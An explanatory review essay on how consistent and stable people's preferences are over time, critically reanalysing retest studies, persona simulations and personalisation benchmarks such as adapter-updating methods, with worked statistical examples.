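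Inconsistency also limits how well a model can predict ratings. If each rating is a person's true opinion plus an independent error, the retest correlation r is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true opinions. A model that predicted those opinions perfectly would then correlate with the ratings at √r. This maximum is about 0.81 for the dilemmas (r = 0.66) and 0.84 for the artworks in Leder and colleagues' study (r = 0.71).

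That second figure helps interpret the art study by Bethi and colleagues, whose models' predictions correlated with a person's own ratings at 0.40 at best. If their five raters were nearly as consistent as Leder and colleagues' participants, noise in the test ratings can explain only a small part of the shortfall.

Both calculations assume independent errors. If people remember what they said last time, they will repeat some of their errors, and both their consistency and the ceiling will look too high.

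### Telling noise from change

A single retest can't distinguish noise from drift, so it's necessary to compare how often people's answers agree after different intervals. Noise alone should cause as much disagreement after a day as after a year, so agreement stays constant at some level below 100%. If preferences are changing, agreement falls as the interval grows.

The fall can also give the size of the change. Let A₀ be the agreement over a short gap and d(t) the share of preferences that have flipped after time t. Then:

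A(t) = A₀ − d(t) × (2A₀ − 1)

With A₀ at 85%, flipping 10% of Ana's preferences lowers agreement by only 7 points, to 78%, because errors cancel some of the flips. The 10% can be recovered from the two agreement rates as (85 − 78) / 70. Without the short retest, all 22 disagreements in 100 might look like drift, more than twice the true 10.

The invented figures below show three patterns.

| Cause of disagreement | Same hour | One week | Six months | One year |
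| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise only | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Noise, plus memory or a passing mood | 92% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Noise, plus lasting change | 85% | 85% | 81% | 78% |

Studies need more than two gaps to detect the pattern in the middle row, where agreement falls at first and then levels off. People remember answers they gave an hour ago, and a bad mood affects everything they answer that afternoon, so agreement is higher at very short gaps. With only an hour's gap and a week's gap, researchers would mistake the early fall for drift. The same people also need to answer the same questions at every gap, otherwise agreement may fall because careful participants have left or the later questions are harder.

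Agreement that stays level over time can also be misleading. In the dilemma study, 241 of the participants rated everything a third time, a week later. The correlation between their second and third ratings was 0.74, up from 0.66 between the first and second. People may have become more consistent with practice, or the less consistent ones may have dropped out. Either effect could hide a modest amount of real change in a longer study.

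Three rounds also make it possible to test whether a changed answer is noise or a lasting change of mind. Suppose someone's first two answers differ. If the difference is only noise, neither answer is more likely to reflect their real preference, so the third should match each of them half the time. If they have changed their mind for good, the third should usually match the second.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that when a person's rating of a dilemma crossed the midpoint between the first two rounds, the odds of it crossing again between the second and third were 4.9 times as high as when it had not. If every change had been lasting, an earlier crossing should not have made another more likely, and the ratio would be about 1. In a simple model where everyone has the same error rate and nobody's opinion changes, a 14% reversal rate gives a ratio of about 11. The comparison is rough,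 partly because their analysis adjusts for differences between people and between dilemmas, but a ratio well above 1 means that many of the reversals didn't last, though some may have.

Participants' own reports support the same conclusion. Nearly half had thought about or discussed the dilemmas between rounds, but only 16% reported changing their mind as a result. The people who reported this made about 19% of the reversals. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking barely predicted who would change.

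Two or three weeks is too short to learn much about drift, so these studies mainly provide a baseline for how often people contradict themselves. Keswani and colleagues used the same kind of question in their 404-person kidney study to examine how well personal models remain accurate from one session to another.

### Traits, states and measurement error

Between a lasting preference and a random error there is a third possibility. Ana may want short replies whenever she is at work and long ones at home. Her answers then vary, but in a way that a model could predict if it knew where she was. Psychologists call this a state. Latent State-Trait theory splits a measurement into a stable trait, a state that depends on the situation, and measurement error:

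score = trait + state + error

The distinction affects the noise ceiling, which is higher for a model that has information about Ana's situation than for one that has to treat her states as noise.

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's online behaviour is trait and how much is state. They took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, one from each of three subreddits (forums on one topic). They used two text-analysis methods to extract features from every post. GPT-4o, a language model, then used the features to fill in psychological questionnaires as if it were the post's author. This gave scores on 26 dimensions, including personality, values and attitudes to risk. The researchers found that 72–74% of the variance in these scores lay within persons and 26–28% between them, and concluded that state matters two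 to three times as much as trait.

The 72–74% includes measurement error as well as state. Harry and colleagues estimate the two together, and no user has two posts from the same subreddit, which would be the equivalent of a retest. The error appears to be very large, since the two methods' scores for the same trait in the same post had an average correlation of only 0.06.

Harry and colleagues reply that the two methods agree on the overall shape of a post's profile across the 26 dimensions, with an average correlation of 0.71. However, their formula appears to use the scores before they are put on a common scale. Some questionnaires run from 1 to 5 and others up to 7, and most people score higher on kindness than on gambling. Two profiles could therefore match well even if neither method had picked up anything about the post's author.

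Even the 26–28% between persons is mostly an artefact of having only three posts per user. Suppose the scores were pure noise with a variance of 1. Each person's average of three scores would still vary, with a variance of 1/3. Treating that as real variation between people gives a between-person share of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25%, even though people don't differ at all. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error inflates the share. They also argue that noise would not have produced such similar shares on all 26 dimensions, but by this calculation it would produce 25% on every one.

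*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) reanalysed the five personality traits with a correction for this bias, and the share of variation between persons fell to about 1%. The paper presents this as evidence that nearly all of the variation comes from one person behaving differently across situations, but the correction removes noise only from the share between persons and leaves it in the other 99%. If the measurements are bad enough, almost all of the variation will appear to be within persons, however stable the people are.

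Some of the variation follows the context. For example, posts in a forum for people with suicidal thoughts scored higher on neuroticism, and posts about personal finance scored higher on valuing security. These differences could reflect the writer's state or just the subject of the post. To measure how much comes from the writer's state, researchers would need at least two posts by the same person in the same kind of situation. The scores also describe personality as expressed in text, so even that measurement wouldn't show how much people's preferences between replies vary.

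### Scoring a simulation against a person's own consistency

Researchers who build simulations of real people have started to use retest data in their scoring. Harry and Feng describe the best-known case, a 2024 study by Park and colleagues. A language model read the transcript of a two-hour interview with each of 1,052 people and then answered survey questions as that person. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the simulations reached 83% of participants' own retest consistency. The score divides one agreement by another:

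normalised accuracy = agreement between simulation and person / agreement between the person's two sets of answers

Normalised accuracy is fairer than raw accuracy because it doesn't penalise the simulation for questions on which people contradict themselves. But a model can score above 100%, and guessing scores above 0%. If questions have two options and people agree with themselves 85% of the time, guessing scores 50/85, or 59%. An ideal model with a raw accuracy of 92% scores 108%, because it predicts the second set of answers better than the person's own first set does. A normalised accuracy of 83% corresponds to a raw accuracy of about 71%, which is only halfway between guessing and the ideal model. These numbers don't apply directly to Park and colleagues' result, because many survey questions have more than two options, which makes guessing less successful. Still, a normalised score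 should be reported with the raw agreement and the score for guessing.

Harry and Feng object that this kind of scoring only tests whether a simulation can repeat what a person says on the same kind of survey. A simulation could do that well and still misjudge how the person would act in a new situation. In their test, they had Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, play the 1,667 Reddit users in the subreddits where those users had posted. When the model had a fixed profile for each user, differences between users accounted for 91% of the variance in its personality ratings, compared with 1% in the real posts. Harry and Feng conclude that the model made people far too consistent. Some of that contrast probably comes from the measurements, since the model rated itself directly, while the real users' scores were noisy estimates from their posts.

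Harry and Feng also checked whether the simulations captured how a person departs from what is typical of similar people in a given subreddit. The correlation was close to zero for all three designs, including the fixed profile (0.026) and the one that chose a different identity for each situation (0.004). They note that noise in the posts would keep the correlation well below 1 even for a perfect simulation. Without a retest, we can't tell how far below. If the departures in two posts by the same user in the same subreddit had a correlation of only 0.01, the best possible score would be 0.10.

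## How much do preferences change over weeks, months and years?

The retest studies lasted only two or three weeks. Over longer periods, a person's choices can change in several ways, some of which don't involve preference drift.

### Four ways for choices to change

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) distinguishes four patterns that an assistant may find in a user's record: abrupt change, gradual change, recurring change and switching between contexts. The last column of the table shows what would happen if someone answered the same question every month without making a mistake.

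| Pattern | Everyday example | Agreement with the first answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abrupt | A new parent wants 15-minute recipes instead of elaborate ones | Drops at once and stays low |
| Gradual | A coffee drinker likes a little less sugar each month | Falls slowly |
| Recurring | Someone prefers iced drinks in summer and hot ones in winter | Falls for six months, then recovers |
| Context-dependent | An engineer wants short replies in daily meetings and detailed ones in design reviews | Depends on the setting, not on the date |

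Only the abrupt and gradual patterns are drift. For the recurring pattern, the result depends heavily on when the second test takes place. The person's taste in drinks would look reversed if retested after six months, but constant if retested after a year. The engineer could give completely different answers a day apart if one test took place in a meeting and the other in a design review.

It isn't always clear whether a person's preference has changed or only their context. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether language models keep up with changing users, describes a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice. Her preference may have changed, or she may always have wanted whatever suited her job. In 1977 the economists Stigler and Becker took a position close to the second, treating tastes as stable and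 explaining apparent changes by people's accumulated experience. For a preference model, it matters mainly whether the model has information about the new job, because without it the model's predictions will be wrong in either case.

### 160 people over 13 weeks

Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times, about two weeks apart, to set how often their simulated users' preferences change. In each survey, participants rated the same 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. About half were concrete, such as spicy food, crowded places or the time of day for an activity. The rest concerned values and ways of working, such as taking risks, planning, competing or making sacrifices to help others.

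Participants also named a new experience they planned to have before the following survey, picked six preferences they thought it could change, and rated those six. About two weeks later, they said whether the plan had gone ahead and gave the six ratings again. The full dataset has 83,024 ratings and 960 reports on planned experiences.

The main result covers 470 events that had happened or were under way and for which participants gave all six ratings both times. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this measure, 17.5% of events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). In those events, the ratings that moved by at least three points changed by 3.64 points on average, more than half the length of the scale.

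The three-point threshold makes a large difference to the result.

| Minimum movement | Events where two to five ratings moved that far | Average number of ratings that did | Average size of their change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 points |

Li and colleagues chose three points to capture large changes. The upper limit is five ratings because their simulator changes two to five preferences at a time, so an event after which all six ratings moved doesn't count. The limit probably matters most in the first row, where small movements are common.

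The 17.5% is not a general rate of preference change, because participants picked the six preferences they thought the event might affect, and these were more likely than most to change. The events were also new experiences that people had planned, which excludes many disruptive events, such as an illness or losing a job. The surveys did ask about other significant events, but the main estimate doesn't include them.

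The participants were an unusual group. Nearly all were aged 18 to 39, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. People who label data for a living may use rating scales more consistently than others, or may hurry through surveys. The dataset also includes only people who completed all seven surveys.

### How much of the 17.5% is inconsistency?

Some of these ratings would have changed even if nothing had happened. Li and colleagues don't report how often ratings changed without an event, or any correction for inconsistent answers, so part of the 17.5% may come from people answering the same question differently each time.

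A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. Suppose nobody's preferences change, but each rating has some probability p of moving by three points or more through error. If errors are independent, the chance that two to five of six ratings move that far is:

1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p(1 − p)⁵ − p⁶

The subtracted terms are the chances that none, exactly one, or all six of them move. The first four rows below use invented error rates.

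| Errors of three points or more | Events that would count | Average number of ratings moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of ratings, for everyone | 3% | 2.1 |
| 9% of ratings, for everyone | 10% | 2.1 |
| 13% of ratings, for everyone | 18% | 2.2 |
| 30% of ratings for three people in ten, 1% for the rest | 17% | 2.6 |
| Observed by Li and colleagues | 17.5% | 2.6 |

An error rate of 13% would be enough to produce the headline figure of 17.5% with no real change in preferences. The dilemma study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, which also used a seven-point scale, gives some idea of a plausible error rate. In that study, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint. If two-thirds of those moved by three points or more, the error rate was about 9%, which would account for roughly half of the 17.5%. This is only a rough guide, because people may be surer of how much they like spicy food than of whether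 to sacrifice one person for five.

Independent errors would produce about 2.2 large rating changes per qualifying event, but the observed average was 2.6, so large changes cluster more than chance predicts. An event that really changed several related preferences would cause such clustering, but so would a bad mood or a few careless participants, as the fourth row shows. That row assumes extreme carelessness, since even someone answering at random would change only 41% of ratings by three points or more. Errors seem unlikely to explain everything, but the published figures don't rule it out.

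Li and colleagues' released data contain two possible controls. The first is the set of cases where the planned event was cancelled or delayed. Participants still rated their six preferences again, but the researchers left these cases out of the main estimate. If two to five ratings moved by three points after 12% of cancelled events, for example, the events that went ahead would explain only about 5 or 6 of the 17.5 percentage points. This control is imperfect because cancellation may itself affect people. The second control is the 52 preferences that everyone rated seven times, most of which were unrelated to any particular event.

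Even real changes may not last. The 17.5% figure comes from comparing one survey with the next, so the second rating could come days after the experience, while someone is still excited or disappointed. Taken literally, the figure also implies that a person with one such event every fortnight would have a large shift in several preferences four or five times a year. Some of those shifts presumably reverse. Participants kept rating the preferences from earlier events in later surveys, so researchers can check how many did.

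### Can people predict their own changes?

In the first survey, participants predicted how they would rate each of the 52 preferences at two-week intervals over the next twelve weeks. They updated these predictions in later surveys, and from the third survey on they could explain ratings that differed from an earlier prediction by two or more points.

In 2003, the economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin described projection bias, people's tendency to expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. If this bias affects such forecasts, they should show less change than the later ratings do. Li and colleagues point out that their dataset can be used to test this, but they don't report how accurate the forecasts were.

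Inconsistent answers make it harder to test for projection bias. Suppose someone's true liking for crowded places stays at 4, and she rates it 4, 5, 3 and 4 over four surveys. A forecast of 4 every time varies less than her ratings, but it is the best forecast she could make. To show projection bias, researchers would need to show that people fail to predict lasting changes, for instance by checking whether forecasts fall further behind the ratings as the interval grows.

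If users can accurately predict changes in their own preferences, they could update a personal model in advance. Otherwise, the model has to detect the changes from their later choices.

### From weeks to years

Thirteen weeks of data can't simply be scaled up to a year, because the change over a year depends on whether shifts accumulate or fade. The table shows how far a typical rating would be from its starting point under three simple assumptions, in multiples of the typical two-week shift.

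| What moves the ratings | After 2 weeks | After 12 weeks | After a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inconsistency only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes that fade by half every two weeks | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Lasting changes in random directions | 1 | 2.4 | 5.1 |

Lasting changes that are independent of one another grow with the square root of time, so the typical change is about 2.4 times the one-fortnight change after six fortnights and 5.1 times after 26. The ends of a real seven-point scale would limit the last figure. Changes that fade quickly reach a plateau within weeks. The three patterns look identical after a fortnight but differ clearly after twelve weeks, so the 52 repeated ratings could give a first indication of which is closest to the truth. Recurring preferences would still be a problem, since the study covers only a quarter of a year.

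Li and colleagues note that life-course research follows broad personality traits over years and doesn't record the everyday preferences that an assistant deals with. One study they cite, by Specht, Egloff and Schmukle (2011), examines how age and major life events affect whether a group's average trait levels stay the same (mean-level stability) and whether its members keep their positions relative to one another (rank-order stability).

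A group's average preference can change without any change in how its members rank, and vice versa. Suppose three people rate their willingness to take risks at 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. If they answer 2, 4 and 6 ten years later, their order is the same and the correlation between the two sets of answers is 1, but all three have become more cautious, and a model fitted to their old choices would recommend investments that are now too risky for them. If they instead answer 8, 6 and 4, the average is still 6, but the boldest and the most cautious have changed places.

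A claim that attitudes to risk, values or tastes are stable over many years therefore needs to specify what stayed the same. A high correlation across people shows that they kept similar positions relative to each other, but a preference model has to predict how one person chooses between options. Ana's choices between the same paintings could change even if she remained more fond of abstract art than most people. The most informative long study would repeat identical comparisons after several years, with a retest after a short interval as a baseline.

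### What people click on and buy

Records of behaviour are much larger than surveys and don't rely on people to keep answering questions. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, uses over a million social media events, including likes, saves, long views and skips, from 200 users over 30 days. It classifies 1,554 sustained trajectories, each following one user's engagement with one category of content.

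| Trajectory | Share | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforced | 77% | The user keeps coming back to the category |
| Diminishing | 13% | Engagement fades |
| Emerging | 8% | Engagement grows into a new focus |
| Bursty | 1% | A short spike |

On this evidence, about a fifth of interests rose or faded within a month. Some of these changes are probably temporary. Jiang and colleagues mention interests tied to a trip or a purchase, which fade once it is over. A 30-day window also can't show whether a fading interest will return. The share of steady interests may also be too high, because the classification covers only sustained trajectories and the benchmark's user profiles leave out long-term preferences without many supporting events, so they may miss passing enthusiasms.

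A more serious limitation is that the 200 users are synthetic. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the histories of about ten real users with similar interests and draws synthetic users from each pool. If one member of a pool gives up baking while another takes it up, a synthetic user can appear to have a steady interest in baking. Sampling can also make interests appear to change when no real person's did, for example if the early events come mostly from one person and the later ones from another. The 77% and 13% therefore describe blended histories, and the figures for individuals could be higher or lower.

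Bae (2026), in *MEMOIR*, a recommendation method, analysed Amazon reviews by 99,355 people in two broad areas, electronics and clothing (including shoes and jewellery), and reached a much more dramatic conclusion. Bae grouped each person's reviews by month and combined three measures into a drift score:

- how much the mix of product categories differed between one active month and the next
- how much the person's average rating varied from month to month
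- what share of the products were new to that person

The average difference in category mix was 0.795, on a scale where 0 means the same mix and 1 means no category in common. In a typical month, every product was new. Bae concludes that preferences change substantially even among the quarter of users with the lowest drift scores.

A high drift score doesn't show that someone's tastes have changed, because a person with completely fixed tastes would also get one. For example, a man might like five categories equally and review one product a month. Two successive reviews would fall in the same category a fifth of the time, for a difference of 0, and in different categories the rest of the time, for a difference of 1. His average on the first measure would be 0.80, close to the figure for real users. If he never buys the same product twice, the third measure is 1. If he also gives everything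 five stars, the second measure is 0 and his drift score is (0.80 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.60, compared with an average of 0.695 for Bae's users.

Bae's recommendation results also raise doubts about whether the score measures real change in preferences. If it did, high scorers' next purchases should be harder to predict from their earlier ones. Of the four recommenders Bae compared on this point, two ranked the next product less accurately for high scorers than for low scorers, but the other two ranked it more accurately. Removing the division into months also lowered the ranking score of Bae's own method only slightly, from 0.0643 to 0.0633. The reviews show that people keep buying different things, but this doesn't establish that their preferences have changed.

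### Clicks depend on what people are shown

Even a real shift in what someone clicks on may not reflect a change in her preferences. The number of clicks on a topic is the number of items she is shown multiplied by the share she clicks, and the platform controls how many she is shown.

Suppose Ana clicks on half of the cooking videos and half of the hiking videos she sees. In January her feed contains 60 cooking videos and 40 hiking videos, so she clicks on 30 and 20. In March it contains 20 cooking videos and 80 hiking videos, so she clicks on 10 and 40. Cooking has fallen from 60% of her clicks to 20%. A system based only on clicks would register less interest in cooking and more in hiking, although she responds to both exactly as before. If the platform then uses those clicks to choose her next videos, it will show her even less cooking, and the apparent change will continue.

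When Jiang and colleagues look for the motives behind a user's behaviour, they allow for this by including algorithmic exposure, trends, mood and habitual scrolling among the possible explanations. Their data also include skipped items, which make up 63.8% of all events, so one could divide engagement by the number of items shown. That would correct the example above, but it wouldn't account for the platform showing Ana worse cooking videos, or for her getting bored after watching many of them.

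Exposure can also change what people like. After two months of hiking videos, Ana may really have become keener on hiking. Her preference would then have drifted, partly because of the platform. The most direct way to find out is to offer her the same choices as in January, so that the platform's selection doesn't affect the comparison. A change in someone's Amazon reviews may also not reflect a change in taste, since what they buy also depends on prices, stock and what has just broken.

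### A stable average can hide changing people

Chatbot developers often look at aggregate preferences, which are very stable. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena. The preference margin between two chatbots is the winner's share of the votes minus 50%, excluding ties. Lee compared each pair's margin after its first 50 judgements with its final margin and found a rank correlation of 0.93. Pairs that started almost level tended to still be almost level after more than 200 judgements.

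The 0.93 may be somewhat inflated, because the final margins may include the first 50 judgements. If they do, up to a quarter of the votes for a pair with 200 votes are in both figures. Lee also counts votes rather than days, so the result doesn't show how long the margins remained stable.

Lee's analysis doesn't follow individual voters, so it can't show how many of them changed their minds. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer chatbot A and 40 prefer chatbot B. A year later, 20 of A's supporters have moved to B and 20 of B's have moved to A. The split is still 60 to 40, although 40% of people have changed their minds. If a share p of people prefer one of two options, up to 2 × min(p, 1 − p) of all the people can switch without changing the split. That is 80% of people for a 60–40 split and everybody for an even split.

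A pooled model's prediction for the group would be as accurate as before, but personal models for the 40 people who switched would now get this comparison wrong.

When the majority is larger, fewer people can switch preferences in opposite directions without changing the overall split. Among the 34 pairs that Lee analysed with at least 200 judgements, the median margin was 32 points from an even split, or about 82 to 18, so at most 36% of people could switch without changing that split. Individual taste could matter most in the pairs with the smallest margins, and for those pairs a stable average is the weakest evidence that individual preferences stayed the same.

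Average preferences can also shift when nobody's own preferences have changed. If the early voters on a site are mostly programmers and the later ones mostly students, the margin between two chatbots may shift because different people are voting on different questions.

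## How much accuracy does a personal model lose as it ages?

The most direct way to measure how much accuracy a personal model loses as it ages is to train it on one person's choices, leave it unchanged, and test it on her later choices. Keswani and colleagues did this with people's choices between kidney patients. Of the studies discussed here, theirs comes closest to measuring this loss, but it covers only about eight days.

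### Five sessions of kidney choices

The researchers recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, with at most three days between sessions. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they analysed the 404 who had completed at least three sessions. Of these, 318 completed at least four and 132 completed all five. Consecutive sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five took 201 hours from start to finish.

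Each session had 60 pairs of patients and took about 22 minutes. For most pairs, the researchers drew the patients' eight features at random, using the same method in every session. Later sessions therefore had the same kind of pairs as earlier ones, so a change in the pairs can't explain a fall in accuracy.

Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled. In two of these pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. Two more pairs had two features favouring each patient and four equal, and the last two had four favouring each. Like Boerstler and colleagues, Keswani and colleagues measured response stability as the share of repeats on which a person made their own more common choice. People departed from that choice on 6% to 20% of repeats on average, depending on the pair, and did so least often when nearly all the features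 favoured the same patient. Two of a person's answers to the same pair differ more often than this, as in the earlier study.

Answers were less stable when a person's Bradley-Terry model scored the two patients almost equally, when the person considered more features, and when they spent longer deciding. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changed answers are not just random noise. But the Bradley-Terry model predicts less stable answers for patients with nearly equal scores even if the person's preferences never change.

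### Do people change how they decide?

The second measure, model stability, compares the rules people seem to follow in different sessions. The researchers fitted a separate logistic regression to each person's 60 choices in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs and corrected the agreement for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

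If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is 0.6. Identical predictions give 1.

Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the rank correlation between stability and the time gap was only −0.12, so the gap accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in ranks. Even this weak correlation may not be caused by time passing. It is calculated from all participants' sessions together, so it could arise partly because people who take longer breaks are less consistent anyway. Practice could also contribute, since by the fifth session a participant has already judged 240 pairs. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, which Keswani and colleagues suggest could be due to mental fatigue or to participants working out what they think.

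Sixty choices also give only a rough estimate of someone's rule, as Boerstler and colleagues showed with a simulated participant. This imprecision lowers agreement at every time gap, so it makes individuals look less stable than they are but doesn't explain the small decline with time.

The researchers split participants at the median on answer stability and model stability. Of the participants, 147 were stable on both measures, 153 were unstable on both, 49 had stable answers but unstable models, and 55 had unstable answers but stable models.

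The split on model stability may be flawed. As written, the formula adds up one stability score for each pair of consecutive sessions, so someone with five sessions has four scores and someone with three has two. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, people who left early were more likely to count as unstable.

Among people who were unstable on both measures, Keswani and colleagues report large changes in how much weight each feature received, with a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the amount of change. That correlation is much less informative than it looks, because the amount of change is a running total of squared changes between consecutive sessions. The total can never fall, and random error in the session models would also make it rise.

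### Higher error for inconsistent people

To see how instability affects prediction, the researchers trained two small neural networks for each person on a random 80% of that person's choices and tested them on the other 20%. The network built on the Bradley-Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The pooled model, a fine-tuned GPT-2, made more errors than the personal networks in all four groups, but its error rate differed by only 5 points between the same two groups. The pooled model was trained on half of everyone's choices and each personal network on 80% of one person's, so they differed in the amount of personal data as well as in architecture.

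The training and test choices came from the same sessions, so the 16 points don't measure ageing. They aren't good evidence of changing preferences either, because the researchers grouped people by how inconsistent they were in the same data the models had to predict, and inconsistent answers are harder to predict whatever causes them.

Suppose one person goes against their own fixed preferences on 4% of choices and another does so on 20%. A model that matched both people's preferences perfectly would still have an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the second person. If a pooled model matched each person's preferences only 65% of the time, its error rate would be about 5 points higher for the second person, since 16 × (2 × 0.65 − 1) = 4.8. Differences in how consistently people choose could therefore produce both gaps without anyone's preferences changing.

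### Error as the models get older

To test ageing, the researchers trained a network on a single session, then tested it unchanged on all the later ones. They calculated its error over batches of ten consecutive answers. For people who were unstable on both measures, error rose with the number of answers since training if the network was trained on session 1, 3 or 4. For session 2, the rise was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

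A rising error rate is better evidence of ageing than a high error rate, because constant noise should raise error equally at every age. The study's appendix regresses error on the logarithm of the number of answers since training and gives the slope for each of the four groups. The table uses these slopes to show how much error rises between the 10th and 60th answers after training, assuming the logarithm is natural.

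| Group | Session 1 model | Session 2 model | Session 3 model | Session 4 model | Average | Average, second network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable on both | 1.1 points | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Stable answers, unstable models | −0.2 | 1.1 | 4.5 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Unstable on both | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

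Keswani and colleagues describe the rise in error as smaller outside the least stable group. But with the Bradley-Terry network, the average rise was about the same for people with unstable answers whether or not their models were stable. Error also rose for people who were stable on both measures. The two middle groups have only about 50 people each, which probably explains why their figures vary so much.

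The longest test ran from session 1 to the end of session 5. On the fitted curve, error rose from about 27% at the 10th answer to 31% at the 240th for people who were unstable on both measures, and from about 15% to 17% for people who were stable on both. The models therefore appeared to lose 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy through ageing in about eight days.

These results are less certain than the published statistics suggest. The researchers could test a session 4 model only on session 5, which 132 people completed. That gives at most 7,920 answers, or 792 separate batches of ten, but the regression has 6,117 data points, so the batches must overlap or repeat, and the same answer counts several times. If a new batch starts at every answer, an ordinary regression makes the t-values too large by a factor of about 3.2 (√10). The three significant t-values for the least stable group (7.2,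 6.2 and 5.9) would fall to about 2.3, 2.0 and 1.9, close to the usual threshold of 2.

Fatigue could also explain the rise, and more simply than preference drift. For session 4 models, the whole rise happened within session 5, which lasted about 22 minutes, and in the least stable group it was the steepest of the four. People are unlikely to change their moral views for good in 22 minutes, but they may well get tired and answer less carefully. The logarithmic curve also puts three-quarters of the rise between the 1st and 240th answers in the first 60, so fatigue within a session could look like ageing in the other tests too.

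Comparing the same stage of successive sessions would help to separate the model's ageing from fatigue within a session. If a session 1 model makes more errors on the first ten answers of session 5 than on the first ten of session 2, fatigue within a session can't explain the difference. Keswani and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check this. The team did not run the pooled GPT-2 on the ageing test, because a single session has too little data to fine-tune it for one person. A pooled network trained on everybody's first session would show whether people in general became harder to predict.

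### Updating a person's adapter

*SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses much longer records to test a method that updates each user's adapter as new writing arrives. The two tasks were writing the abstract of a researcher's next paper from its title, and writing an Amazon review from the product description, the star rating and the reviewer's short summary. Each task had 100 users. Each researcher had more than 500 publications, and each reviewer had more than 300 reviews.

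Kim and Kim divided every record into five successive periods. They trained the starting adapter on the first period, then introduced the other four one at a time. Within each period, the earliest 90% of texts were available for training and the latest 10% were used for testing.

The difficulty is deciding which new texts show a real change in the user and which are ordinary variation. *SPRInG* gives each text a drift score, which compares its probability under the user's current adapter with its probability under the base model, the language model without any adapter:

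drift score = −log(p_adapter / p_base) + α × log(p_base)

The first part is high when the text is less probable under the adapter than under the base model, which suggests that the text contains a pattern the adapter hasn't learned. The second part is meant to screen out badly formed text, which is improbable under the base model too. Kim and Kim set α to 1. The invented examples below use the average probability per token (a word or part of a word).

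| New text | Base model | Adapter | First part | Second part | Drift score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the user's familiar style | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.41 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| In a style new to this user | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.41 | −1.20 | −0.80 |
| Garbled | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.69 | −3.91 | −3.22 |

The text in a new style gets the highest score. In the real data, this screening removed an "abstract" that was only a note about which journal an article came from.

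*SPRInG* then trains the user's adapter on the 30% of new texts with the highest scores, starting from the adapter's previous weights. Afterwards, it rescores the texts and keeps up to 50 that the adapter still handles badly. When it writes something new, it looks for similar texts among the texts it kept. If any are similar enough, it averages the word probabilities it gets with and without them.

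### Does the drift score detect drift?

*SPRInG* always picks the top 30% of a person's new texts by score, so it updates the adapter just as much for a user who hasn't changed as for one who has. The score ranks the texts but can't show whether the person's preferences have drifted. Kim and Kim acknowledge that an abrupt change of topic or a passing phase can produce a high score.

Their own checks raise a more serious doubt about whether the adapter helps to choose the texts. They varied α from zero, where only the comparison with the adapter counts, to infinity, where the method ignores the adapter and picks the texts to which the unpersonalised base model assigns the highest probability. Performance hardly changed. On abstracts, the ROUGE-1 word-overlap score was 32.4 with α at zero and 32.3 with α at infinity, compared with 31.2 for a random 30% of texts.

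Kim and Kim explain that the two parts of the score are correlated (0.66 for abstracts and 0.32 for reviews), so they often select the same texts. That may be right, but then the improvement over random selection isn't evidence that the method found changes in the user. On reviews, there was almost no improvement, with 31.3 for the chosen texts and 31.2 for random ones.

Texts with high drift scores tended to be ones that the current adapter predicted relatively well. The rank correlation between a text's drift score and its difficulty for the adapter was −0.70 for abstracts and −0.34 for reviews. One would expect the opposite, since an ageing model should do badly on texts that reflect a change. Kim and Kim don't select texts by difficulty alone, because a text can also be hard when it is badly written.

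### Frozen and updated adapters

Kim and Kim don't test an adapter trained on the first period and then left unchanged, so their study doesn't measure the ageing gap. The closest comparisons are with the base model and with adapters trained on different parts of the record. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for abstracts.

| Method | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
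| Base model, no personal data | 30.2 | 30.2 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Adapter trained on the current period only | 32.1 | 32.0 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Adapter trained on all periods so far | 31.9 | 30.5 | 29.2 | 28.2 |
| *SPRInG* | 34.6 | 35.3 | 35.1 | 35.1 |

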